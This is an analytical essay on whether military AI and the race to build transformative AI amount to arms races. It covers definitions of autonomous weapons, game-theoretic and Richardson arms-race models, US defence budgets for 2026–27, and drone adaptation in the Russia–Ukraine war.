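# Autonomous weapons, arms races and the race to build transformative AI first

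## Two contests that share the name "AI arms race"

People use "AI arms race" to describe two contests. In one, states build up military AI against each other, including drones that find their own targets, software that helps commanders decide what to hit, and tools for planning and logistics. In the other, companies or states try to be first to build an AI system powerful enough to reshape economies and the balance of power. Some governments and companies take part in both, and the two are often discussed as if they were one.

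The best-known use of the phrase in its military sense dates from July 2015, when AI researchers published the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time two AI professors, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, announced the letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The number of signatories later passed 34,000, most of them from outside the field.

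The signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, AI weapons don't need expensive materials that are hard to get, so every significant military could mass-produce them. The signatories expected the weapons to then reach the black market, and after that terrorists, dictators and warlords. They called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In this argument the harm comes from everybody having the weapons, so it hardly matters which state gets them first.

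The "AI arms race" entry on LessWrong, an online forum long interested in AI risk, describes a different contest, in which several parties each try to be the first to develop machine intelligence. The worry starts from an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems. If the benefits go to the group that sets it off while the risks fall on the entire world, every group has a reason to trade safety for speed. The entry adds a separate danger, that the winner behaves badly and has no rival left to restrain it.

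People have always used the phrase loosely. In 2014, a year before the letter, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro warned that an arms race in autonomous weapons was under way. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would become ruler of the world, a remark that fits either contest. Since then commentators have stretched the term to cover chip export controls, data-centre spending and counts of research papers, mostly when comparing the United States and China. Some researchers object to the label, arguing that a team that believes it is in a race has a reason to skip precautions. Scholars who measure arms races use the term more narrowly, for a continuing, abnormally fast military build-up by rivals who react to one another, with no set end.

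### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, gives the most exact definition in common use. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". It defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive.

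The test depends on what the human does, not on how sophisticated the machine is, so old equipment can qualify. The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since 1980, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself in its automatic mode. A sailor can stop it, but the directive still counts it as autonomous, because "operator-supervised" weapons qualify if they need no further input to fire.

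Summaries sometimes blur this point. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, sorts weapons by whether the human is "in the loop" (choosing the targets), "on the loop" (supervising, and able to halt the weapon) or "out of the loop". It applies the definition of an autonomous weapon to the last category and contrasts supervised weapons with it. But the directive's wording includes supervised weapons among autonomous ones. Leaving them out makes autonomous weapons seem newer and rarer than they are.

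The more recent candidate is Russia's V2U drone, which Russian forces have been developing during the war in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the V2U fully autonomous and the closest anyone has come to a drone that needs no operator. The paper also says that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but some pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the confusion may come from CSIS's higher standard for genuine autonomy, which includes planning a route, navigating without GPS and choosing how to strike. The directive's definition covers only selecting and engaging targets, so a drone could fall short of the CSIS standard and still be an autonomous weapon under the directive. The paper doesn't establish whether the V2U regularly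 picks its own targets in combat.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still track, identify and rank objects, time the shot and steer the final approach. With the American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier locks the missile on to a tank, fires and takes cover while it guides itself to the target.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how the operator specifies the target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group instead of a single object, but it has to be a particular group, such as this formation of enemy tanks, and not a model of tank. A drone sent against a column that the operator has picked out is working semi-autonomously, but the same drone sent to destroy any T-72 it finds in the valley is working as an autonomous weapon. Because the same hardware can work in both ways,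 the Department of Defense treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous when it decides which weapons need approval from senior officials.

The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, gives American commanders a shared intelligence picture and helps them find targets. It is not a munition, and people approve the strikes. In Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". By that account, Maven is military AI, which includes any AI that armed forces use, but it is not an autonomous weapon.

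It is unclear how long that will hold. Bloomberg News reported that the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any "agent", whether in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That seems a fair reading of the test, which was always about function. But the paper also claims that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would then fall under the directive. This is much broader, and would include software that only makes recommendations. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update but agrees that there is no consensus on what the term means.

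The Congressional Research Service notes that diplomats have no agreed international definition either, although they have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and about 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban. The United States does not support a ban, and contrary to many news reports, its own policy does not prohibit the weapons. The American definition binds only the American military, but it is close to the one in the 2015 letter. The letter's signatories had in mind armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet pre-set criteria, and they excluded cruise missiles and drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

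### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

*Transformative AI* is AI able to change economies and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term covers any system with such effects, however it works and whether or not it resembles a human mind.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is defined by ability. It means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, at least as well as they do it. *Superintelligence* is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. These are the usual candidates for transformative AI, though neither term strictly implies it. An AGI that cost more to run than the people it replaced might change little, at least at first. A system that was good only at AI research could change a great deal.

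None of the three has an agreed test, so competitors in a race to build one may disagree about what counts as winning and who has won. Those who believe winning matters think it might bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Without a prospect like that, being second to build AGI would be little more than a commercial disappointment.

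Autonomy and general ability are separate properties. A Phalanx gun can fire on its own, but it processes only radar tracks. An AGI that only answered questions would not be an autonomous weapon, however capable it was, because it would not select targets. Even an AI system that broke into an enemy's computer networks would fall outside Directive 3000.09, which excludes cyberspace capabilities. As far as anyone has shown, the AI in today's autonomous weapons is *non-AGI*, which developers build for limited tasks such as guiding a drone or classifying what a camera sees.

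### The security dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

Two ideas from political science and game theory turn up in almost every argument about arms races, and writers often run them together.

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own security make others less secure, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants a war or an advantage, if states cannot tell whether a rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior US defence officials have reasoned in roughly this way, saying that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to. If officials in Beijing or Moscow reason likewise, each side can end up building these weapons because it expects the other to.

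The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game with a particular set of payoffs. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons or hold back. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first and higher numbers being better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B, because the table is symmetrical. They both build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because A would still build even if it were certain that B would hold back.

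A security dilemma need not have these payoffs. Suppose that neither state much wants to be the only one with the weapons, perhaps because of the expense and the diplomatic trouble, so the payoff for building alone falls from 4 to 2.5. A should now hold back if B does (3 against 2.5) and build if B builds (2 against 1). Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and building is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Holding back is better when *p* is greater than two-thirds. Two states that would both rather not build may therefore build anyway if each is only 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back.

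The two games need different remedies. In the second, inspections or a credible promise might be enough, because they only have to raise *p*. In the first, an agreement also has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever breaks it. Much of the disagreement over whether states could restrain military AI is about which game people think states are playing, and no one can observe the payoffs directly.

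Both versions also assume that the contest continues after the choice. A state that falls behind in drones this year can build more next year, or retaliate against a rival that cheats. Neither would be possible in a contest that ends for good when someone crosses a threshold, so it is not obvious that either table describes such a contest well.

### Test and evaluation

Neither table shows whether the weapons work. *Test and evaluation* establishes, before and after fielding, whether a system does what it should under realistic conditions. Engineers run developmental tests while they can still change the design. In later operational tests, the troops who will use the weapon try it out, ideally against people trying to fool it. Under Directive 3000.09, the tests have to give sufficient confidence that an autonomous weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt, and that it completes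 its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks an operator for input. When the software changes, testers have to check that the change has not degraded critical safety features.

The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require the lowest possible risk, because a weapon that never fired would meet that standard but be useless. Someone has to judge what is acceptable, and a rival's progress probably affects that judgement at least sometimes. The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon in cases of "urgent military need". The weapon must still be tested, but a waiver removes the review in which senior officials check the testing before the weapon goes into service.

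For companies building frontier AI, the nearest counterpart is *safety investment*, the money, staff and time a developer devotes to finding and fixing dangerous failures before anyone uses the system. The comparison is loose because an army can test a drone on a range against a stand-in enemy, but it is much less clear how to test a system more capable than the people testing it.

### Three questions

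Rising numbers of autonomous weapons on both sides are not enough to show that each state's programme is speeding up the other's. A state might buy armed drones because its neighbour did, but it might also buy them because it is short of soldiers, is already at war, or wants to support its arms industry.

Evidence that rivals are racing would not show that competition reduces safety work. Two states could race hard and still test thoroughly, if only because commanders dislike weapons that fail. An army with no serious rival could also skimp on testing to save money.

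The definitions alone cannot settle whether the race to be first is different from the military one or the same dilemma with larger stakes. CSIS claims that the first country to build the software layer for autonomous warfare will hold an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power. This claim is about military AI and does not involve AGI, but it still describes a race to be first.

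## What counts as an arms race, and whether military AI is one

Military spending rises for many reasons, and scholars have long disagreed about when a rise counts as an arms race. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the best-known argument that there is no AI arms race, relies on a strict test that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons.

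### Wallace's test

According to Scharre's summary, Wallace defines an arms race as states increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressure. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and heavily interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, which can reach 20 or 25.

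This definition excludes much of what newspapers call an arms race. A state that modernises its forces to compete with a neighbour isn't in an arms race unless its spending rises sharply, and neither is a state whose spending rises sharply while its rival's stays flat.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, needed the definition to study whether arms races make war more likely. For each serious dispute between major powers, he fitted a smooth curve to each side's military spending, then multiplied the two sides' rates of increase before the dispute to get an arms race index. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82 per cent), compared with 3 of the 71 others (4 per cent).

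Four years later Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, tried to replicate this with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, after changing how Wallace had coded the disputes and built the index. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up beforehand. Disputes with a build-up still escalated somewhat more often than the rest, but there were too few such disputes to rule out chance.

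Critics objected to two of Wallace's choices in particular. First, he multiplied the two powers' rates of spending growth, so a one-sided build-up can count as a race. If one power's spending grows by 30 per cent and the other's by 4, the product is 120, almost the same as the 121 for two powers that both grow by 11 per cent. Second, he split the world wars into pairs of countries, so a single war could enter the results many times, each time as a separate arms race that ended in fighting.

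In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) reran the tests with the critics' measures and several sets of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every version, and it held when Sample removed the contested pairs from the world wars. In one version using Diehl's measure, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26 per cent), against 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). Many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years.

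Sample's result seems the most reliable of the three, but by then the share of arms races found to lead to war had fallen from 82 per cent to about a quarter, mostly because researchers had changed what they counted. The result is also only a correlation, and states that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. None of these studies covers software, so calling the competition in military AI an arms race is no basis for estimating how likely it is to end in war.

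### Richardson's equations

Wallace's thresholds measure how fast spending grows, but they can't show whether the rivals are reacting to each other. An older model, by the English mathematician and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson, puts the reaction at the centre. Let *x* be one state's level of arms and *y* its rival's. Richardson supposed that they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

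dy/dt = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of each state's existing arms restrains it from adding more. The constants *g* and *h* stand for everything that would make a state arm even against an unarmed rival, such as a territorial grievance or a powerful arms industry.

The two states' arms settle at a fixed level if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. Suppose *a* = *b* = 0.4, *g* = *h* = 10, and both states start with no arms. If *k* = *l* = 0.2, then *ab* is 0.16 and *kl* is 0.04. The build-up stops when 0.2*y* − 0.4*x* + 10 = 0. Since the two states are identical, *x* = *y*, and both settle at 50. If *k* = *l* = 0.5, *kl* is 0.25, which exceeds *ab*. Each state's arms then grow at a rate of 0.1*x* + 10, which rises with *x*, so the build-up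 never stops.

| Years from the start | Arms of each state, *k* = *l* = 0.2 | Arms of each state, *k* = *l* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 65 |
| 10 | 43 | 172 |
| 20 | 49 | 639 |

The stable case is a problem for any test based on growth alone. When each state has reached 25, its arms are still growing by 5 a year, or 20 per cent. That is well above Wallace's threshold, though the build-up is already halfway to its final level. Fast growth doesn't require a rival either. With *k* = *l* = 0, neither state reacts to the other, but *g* and *h* still raise each state's arms from zero to 25.

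The model also implies that a runaway race requires both states to react to each other. If one state ignores the other, so that *l* is zero, then *kl* is zero and the build-up levels off however strongly the other state reacts. With *k* = 0.5 and the remaining numbers unchanged, the state that ignores its rival stops at 25 and the other at about 56.

The equations are more useful for stating the question than for forecasting, because real states don't have fixed coefficients and no budget can grow without limit. To claim that the United States and China are in an arms race over autonomous weapons is to claim that both *k* and *l* are well above zero, which figures for one country's spending can't establish.

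The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in a 1958 essay (Huntington 1987), also took reaction to be the defining feature of an arms race. He described an arms race as a relationship in which two states' military preparations are "intimately and directly interrelated". A contest could meet that description even if growth stayed well below 10 per cent.

### The case against the label

The political scientist Heather Roff wrote in 2019 that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre quotes her at the start of his own two-part argument.

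Scharre first argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and that most of its uses are civilian. States may well be racing to adopt it, and he thinks the winners could gain a lot. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by 7 per cent, and military power shifted accordingly. But he expects the larger long-term gains from AI to come from productivity and health, and it would be odd to call a contest over those an arms race.

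James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, regards AI competition as mainly a business contest among dozens of private firms. He thinks people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending or to criticise whoever is in office. He points out that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago.

This argument is persuasive about AI as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether there is an arms race in autonomous weapons. A technology that isn't itself a weapon can still be used to build one, as electricity is in guided torpedoes. If two states were each rushing to build drones that select their own targets because the other was doing the same, it wouldn't matter to the question of an arms race that the same technology also helps doctors read scans.

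The other part of Scharre's argument applies to weapons. He accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policies, but he argues that military AI falls short on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's AI-related research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of over $700 billion. In the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals spent growing shares of their national wealth on arms, often for little or no relative gain.

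Wallace's question is about growth, which a share of the budget doesn't measure, but the 0.7 per cent does limit how much AI could have contributed to that growth. AI spending in 2020 was too small to lift the growth of the whole American budget from 4.5 to 10 per cent by itself, because it would have had to rise almost ninefold in one year.

Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that military AI was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. He put AI at about 1 per cent of the defence budget, again drawing on Bloomberg's work, and said the Pentagon's real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter. He called the contest an "adoption competition". American and Chinese forces have access to roughly the same AI, with the leading American laboratories perhaps 6 to 12 months ahead. But he judged the American military to be at least 5 years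 behind the frontier in using it, which would make a lead of a few months in the laboratory matter little.

Scharre rejects the label "arms race" but describes the competition as a security dilemma. He warns that it could speed up war beyond human control or tempt armed forces to cut corners in testing.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

The American figures have changed a lot since then. The budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first with a separate line for autonomy (DefenseScoop, *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*). In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for four times as much for fiscal 2027 (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026). The 2026 and 2027 shares in the last column are calculated from these requests.

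| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of the defence total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI-related research and development (outside estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 | Autonomy and autonomous systems (request) | $13.4 billion | about 1.4% |
| 2027 | Autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (request) | $53.6 billion | about 3.6% |

The rows measure different things. The 2020 estimate covers research on all kinds of AI, including software unrelated to weapons. The 2026 line is mostly for vehicles. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, $9.4 billion of the $13.4 billion is for aircraft, and about $2.6 billion is for boats, underwater craft and ground vehicles. Some of the aircraft are remotely operated, so not all of this money goes to autonomous weapons.

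The 2027 request would increase funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops and buys unmanned systems, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Much of the increase seems to be existing spending under a new label. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request "consolidates" oversight of all unmanned efforts for the first time, including operations, maintenance and training. Before this, the money was scattered around the budget, with autonomy funding in the 2026 request spread across 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

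The rise from $13.4 billion to $53.6 billion is a fairer comparison, but it is still imperfect because the Pentagon also planned to spend about $15 billion from a 2025 law on mass-produced, low-cost weapons such as drones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Spend $151 Billion on Ships, Missiles, Fighter Jets* (2026). If all of that went on drones and none of it was already counted in the $13.4 billion, the increase for 2027 would be about 90 per cent rather than 300. Both figures are many times Wallace's threshold.

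But Wallace's threshold applies to a state's whole military budget, and new categories of weapon nearly always grow fast at first because they start small. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the whole request was for $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the current year's budget. If Congress approved all of it, the increase would be far above the 10 per cent threshold, even after inflation. But autonomy would account for less than a tenth of the increase, and the rest would go to other programmes, including missile defence and munitions.

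Congress may well not approve the money requested for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. All but $1 billion of it depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) described the prospects for such a bill as dim. The House Appropriations Committee approved the $1 billion and called the reconciliation route "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In June 2026 Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that a new reconciliation bill with defence money in it was "not an option". By August only three of the four House and Senate committees had marked up the proposal, according to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's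 FY27 budget* (2026).

Without the reconciliation money, the request falls to $1.15 trillion, about 9 per cent above the current year before adjusting for inflation and just under Wallace's threshold. Pentagon officials put the rise in general defence funding at 22.6 per cent, probably because they left one-off money out of both years. A single year wouldn't settle the question anyway, since Wallace used smoothed rates to avoid being misled by a jump. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the 2026 request for holding regular defence spending below inflation, which would be surprising in an arms race.

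Wallace's test could miss a rapid build-up of autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the bill failed, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect funding for cheap autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). The number of drones could then rise sharply while the total budget barely changed. The test would not detect this build-up, but a rival counting drones would.

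Figures for China are much less complete, because its government publishes no total for military AI or autonomous weapons. Outside analysts generally believe that its true defence budget is larger than the announced one, which has lately grown by about 7 per cent a year before inflation. That rate is above Wallace's norm but well below his threshold, which he required both rivals to exceed at the same time. Unless actual Chinese spending is growing considerably faster than the announced budget, the two countries do not meet his test, even if Congress passes the entire American request.

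The motives are also mixed. The Senate committee names China first among the adversaries that justify more spending, but it also cites the shortage of munitions that American operations in 2026 exposed. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine when he defended the drone money to DefenseScoop, and copying what works in another country's war is not necessarily a reaction to a rival.

### Whether money can measure software

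One objection is that nobody can measure AI in dollars. Battleships and missiles could be counted, as CEPA's Lewis notes, though the numbers didn't show whether a navy could use its ships well. There is no equivalent count for algorithms. According to Scharre, even the Pentagon has no good answer to how much it spends on AI.

The objection is strong. Private companies pay for most AI research, and armed forces can adapt the results for much less than it cost to produce them. Software is also cheap to copy. If an army had 10,000 remotely piloted drones with suitable cameras and processors, and its engineers wrote a program that let the drones find and attack targets without human help, a software update could turn all 10,000 into autonomous weapons for perhaps the price of a few aircraft. The defence budget would barely change, even though this would be one of the larger changes in that army's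 history.

Spending figures can also overstate military AI. Most of the American autonomy budget line pays for airframes, hulls and engines, and money spent on drones with human pilots adds no autonomy. The published totals are therefore too low in some respects and too high in others, and it isn't clear which error is bigger.

This weakens Scharre's use of the 0.7 per cent, since a small share of the budget could conceal a large change in capability. But for the same reason, spending can't show that there is an arms race, even with the fourfold increase in the 2027 request. Anyone who calls this an arms race would need other evidence, such as how many autonomous weapons each side fields, how quickly it replaces them, and whether the timing follows what its rival does.

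Military AI is hard to count, and this may push states towards a race. As Scharre told Rodriguez, a government can see that a rival has three times as many aircraft, but it cannot easily tell whose swarming software is better without fighting to find out. In Richardson's model, each state knows the other's arms exactly. A state that has to guess, and guesses high to be safe, will arm as though *y* were larger than it is, and its rival will then respond to that real increase in arms.

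*Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article co-written by Haydn Belfield, draws on the history of nuclear competition to argue that fears about a rival's capabilities can be overblown. It calls the result "suboptimal arming", a term from the political scientist Charles Glaser for a build-up that doesn't suit the state's security situation. A false claim that there is an arms race can therefore help to start one.

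### Arms races in biology

Biologists also use "arms race" to describe evolution. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, in a 1979 paper that Scharre discusses, wrote of "an unstable runaway escalation" of adaptations and counter-adaptations. As predators evolve sharper sight, prey evolve better camouflage, which favours predators with still sharper sight. Arms races can also occur within a species, for instance among males competing for females. Both sides may change enormously without either gaining on the other.

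Scharre thinks this sense fits one part of the competition in military AI, the pressure to react faster than the enemy. It arguably also fits drones and the defences against them. Whitney said these now evolve "in a timeframe of weeks", while the Pentagon is used to years. A jammer that defeats this month's drones, and a new guidance program that defeats the jammer, may cost very little. Together they are the kind of arms race Dawkins and Krebs had in mind, though neither would show up in Wallace's figures.

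The problem with the biological sense is that it has no threshold, so it includes almost any contest in which opponents adapt to each other, such as those between spammers and spam-filter developers or between most football managers. The evidence about war also doesn't apply to arms races in this broad sense, because Wallace, Diehl and Sample all studied military build-ups by states.

The biological definition of an arms race is still demanding in one respect. A particular change on one side has to provoke a particular response on the other, and that response has to provoke something in return. Two armed forces that improve their drones every month because the components keep getting cheaper do not meet this definition.

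## Whether one state's autonomous weapons speed up another's

The claim that autonomous weapons programmes speed each other up has four premises:

1. Autonomy gives an armed force an edge in speed, numbers or resistance to jamming.
2. Rivals see the edge, or fear it.
3. They answer with more autonomy of their own.
4. They would have done less if the first state had held back.

If all four premises hold in both directions, both of Richardson's reaction terms are positive. Two armies that bought the same drones for unrelated reasons could satisfy the first two, so the argument depends mostly on the last two, which are harder to show.

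### Where autonomy helps

As US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work asked what the United States would do if its competitors went "to Terminators" while its own machines were still only helping people decide. He raised the possibility that "the Terminators are able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Scharre quotes Work in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and calls this a classic security dilemma.

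The qualifier "even if they're bad" matters because Scharre thinks people and machines together still decide better than machines alone. A force that removes the people loses some judgement to gain time, and whether that helps depends on how much firing first matters. Suppose two armed boats detect each other at the same moment. One fires after 2 seconds and the other after 20, because a sailor has to confirm the target. If the first shot usually sinks its target, the slower crew will rarely get to use its better judgement. If the two sides are instead bombing each other's fuel depots over several weeks, an 18-second delay makes no difference.

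Armed forces already automate some tasks, such as defending ships, bases and vehicles against incoming missiles. Scharre worries that competition will spread automation to much more of the battlefield. Each side would automate to keep up, neither would end up ahead, and both would have less control over how a war escalates or ends. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", at which combat moves too fast for human decisions, and American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". Scharre compares this to financial markets, where trading programs that act in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator has the authority to impose a similar halt on states at war.

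The comparison with markets is imperfect because a drone, unlike a trade, has to physically travel to its target. A drone flying 10 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes, which is plenty of time for someone to approve the strike if the radio link holds. The speed argument is therefore still mostly a forecast outside close defence.

The argument from jamming and crew numbers is stronger. CSIS calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can break it, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Remote control also requires a crew, typically three to six people for a Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. At that rate, an army would need 300 to 600 people to fly 100 such drones at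 once.

### What rivals see and what they guess

A state may respond to an advantage it wrongly believes its rival has. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on it. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much.

Because a drone's software is hidden, a state can easily prepare against a capability its rival doesn't have. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a rival's drones can already find and attack targets on their own. Preparing for such drones means a loss of 1 unit whether or not they exist, and being caught unprepared means a loss of 10. The expected loss from not preparing is 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, which is more than 1, so the planner prepares even though the rival probably lacks the capability. If the rival's planner reasons the same way, both states prepare, and each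 can then point to real preparations by the other.

Better information can stop a state from racing against a threat it has overestimated. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs helped to show that it had only a handful. Such photographs can show how many drones a state has, but not what their software does. Still, a state that hides a capability completely gives its rival nothing to react to, so the worst guesses probably come from partial secrecy, when a government shows off an aircraft and only hints at what its software can do.

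Copying is also cheap. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots warns in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that autonomous weapons cost relatively little to make, so they can multiply quickly. This supports the third premise, because a state that falls behind can catch up without repeating the research. It gives less support to the first, because if a rival can copy a program within months of capturing a drone, the lead won't last and there is less reason to rush for it in peacetime, though a few months can still matter a lot in a war.

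#### Talk of a race

Officials can also prompt other states to react by talking about an arms race. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, called for more investment in AI and said that there "might be" an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, was warning of a "digital arms race with China". Scharre quotes both men.

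A false claim that a rival is racing to build autonomous weapons could become true because people act on it. An official might make the claim to win money for a programme, and legislators might vote the money. Analysts in the rival country may then read the speech and the budget, conclude that the other side is building up, and ask for money of their own. This could happen even if everyone involved is sincere.

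Examples of the first stage are easy to find. The later stages are harder to show, because an official who talks about a race usually wants the programme anyway, and a foreign analyst who reads the speech can also see the weapons. Separating out the effect of the talk would take a case in which a rival's programme sped up after the speeches but before anyone had fielded anything, and the remarks by Griffin and Roper don't supply one. It is plausible that such talk speeds up rival programmes, and the history of nuclear competition gives the idea some support, but the evidence is too weak to estimate the size of the effect.

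### Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the clearest evidence of armies reacting to each other's drones. Early on, both sides relied on small drones that pilots steered by radio, and each learned to jam the other's. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely to Russian electronic warfare.

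Changing a drone's radio frequency helped until the other side adjusted its jammers. In 2024 Russian units began using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. Ukrainian units soon did the same. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag.

The other answer was to put some of the guidance on the drone. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the marked object from one camera frame to the next and steers towards it, so the drone can finish the attack after a jammer breaks the link. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, reported in an earlier study in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the rate of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs 5 to 10 drones for each hit without the software and fewer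 than 2 with it. The true gain may be smaller, since the people best placed to supply such figures usually make or use the equipment.

A drone like this is still semi-autonomous. Russia's V2U seems to go further. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described it as able to search for and select targets by itself. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are now routine in Ukraine.

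The scale has also grown. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. It estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. These figures cover drones in general, not autonomous weapons specifically, and most of the drones still depend on a person. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) describes Ukrainian operators who increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they expect people to keep making the decision to strike.

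So the third premise holds in this war, but in a different form from the usual one. Jamming drove each side towards onboard guidance, and each would have had a reason to adopt it even if the enemy's drones had no autonomy. The fibre-optic drones show that autonomy wasn't the only possible answer to jamming.

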